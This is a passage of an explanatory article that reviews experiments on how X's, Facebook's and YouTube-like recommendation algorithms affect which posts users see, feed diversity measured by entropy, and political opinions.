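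None of these studies isolates the algorithm's share of the inequality. *#TulsaFlop* makes the nearest attempt, reporting that plays of TikTok videos correlated at 0.86 with likes but only 0.48 with the creator's followers. The paper takes this as evidence that engagement feedback drives visibility more than following does. But people generally have to watch a video before they like it, so plays and likes would rise together under any ranking.

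Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same time is more informative. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using a browser extension to record the first 100 posts participants would see in each feed. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. X's ranking therefore greatly increased how often these users saw popular posts. The comparison doesn't yield a Gini index for the whole platform, and some of those likes came from earlier promotion by the same algorithm.

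### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the feed changes political opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in the final sample had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

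The extension showed which kinds of account the algorithm promoted.

| Posts from | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Others | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The entropy of these shares is 1.92 bits for the chronological feed and 1.79 bits for the algorithmic one, or 3.8 and 3.4 effective types of account. By this measure, the algorithm narrowed the feed slightly, mainly by removing news. But the measure covers types of account rather than topics, and the shares pool everyone's posts, so individual feeds could have narrowed more or less.

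Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

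Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of this. On the same index, people who moved to the chronological feed scored only 0.02 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the algorithmic one. This comparison had three times as many participants, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who didn't. Posts from these accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. This supports Milli and colleagues' argument that a chronological feed is an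 imperfect baseline because recommendations influence which accounts people follow.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. X showed the algorithmic feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits left the results much the same, but the team acknowledges that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain the asymmetry. Many of them had probably seen the algorithmic feed before they rejected it, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm rather than of seeing it for the first time.

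### Why other experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change reduced engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarisation. The result agrees with the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off. It can't rule out an effect of switching the algorithm on, because Meta's users had already had years to follow accounts the algorithm suggested.

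In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more partisan instead of removing them. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube and found no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes.

The YouTube experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a brief run of one-sided videos polarises viewers. They tested short exposure, while users in the X experiment had seven weeks and could follow new accounts, so the results conflict less than they may seem to. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in polarisation in the X experiment. Opinions on particular issues moved in one direction, which can happen without the two parties growing further apart.

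### Shifting opinions without narrowing the feed

The X experiment shows why a political effect is not evidence of a filter bubble. The table sorts the same posts by political leaning and adds the entropy of each mix.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Not political | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.41 | 1.46 |

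The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts, which made it slightly more diverse because those posts were the rarest of the three kinds. Someone measuring only diversity would have counted the change as an improvement.

For Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4 per cent of political content in the chronological feed to 9.3 per cent in the algorithmic one. This raised the entropy of the political mixture from 0.30 to 0.45 bits, yet Democrats' opinions barely changed. The shift in opinion came mostly from Republicans and Independents. For them, conservative posts rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent of political content, and the entropy was almost unchanged, going from 0.998 to 0.995 bits.

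These percentages don't capture several changes that could have persuaded them. The algorithmic feed showed them more posts from activists on their own side and fewer from news organisations. A report on a criminal investigation and an activist's attack on it can share a topic, and even a political leaning, but affect the reader differently.

The order of posts can also matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party, even though the researchers only reordered posts that X's algorithm had already chosen.
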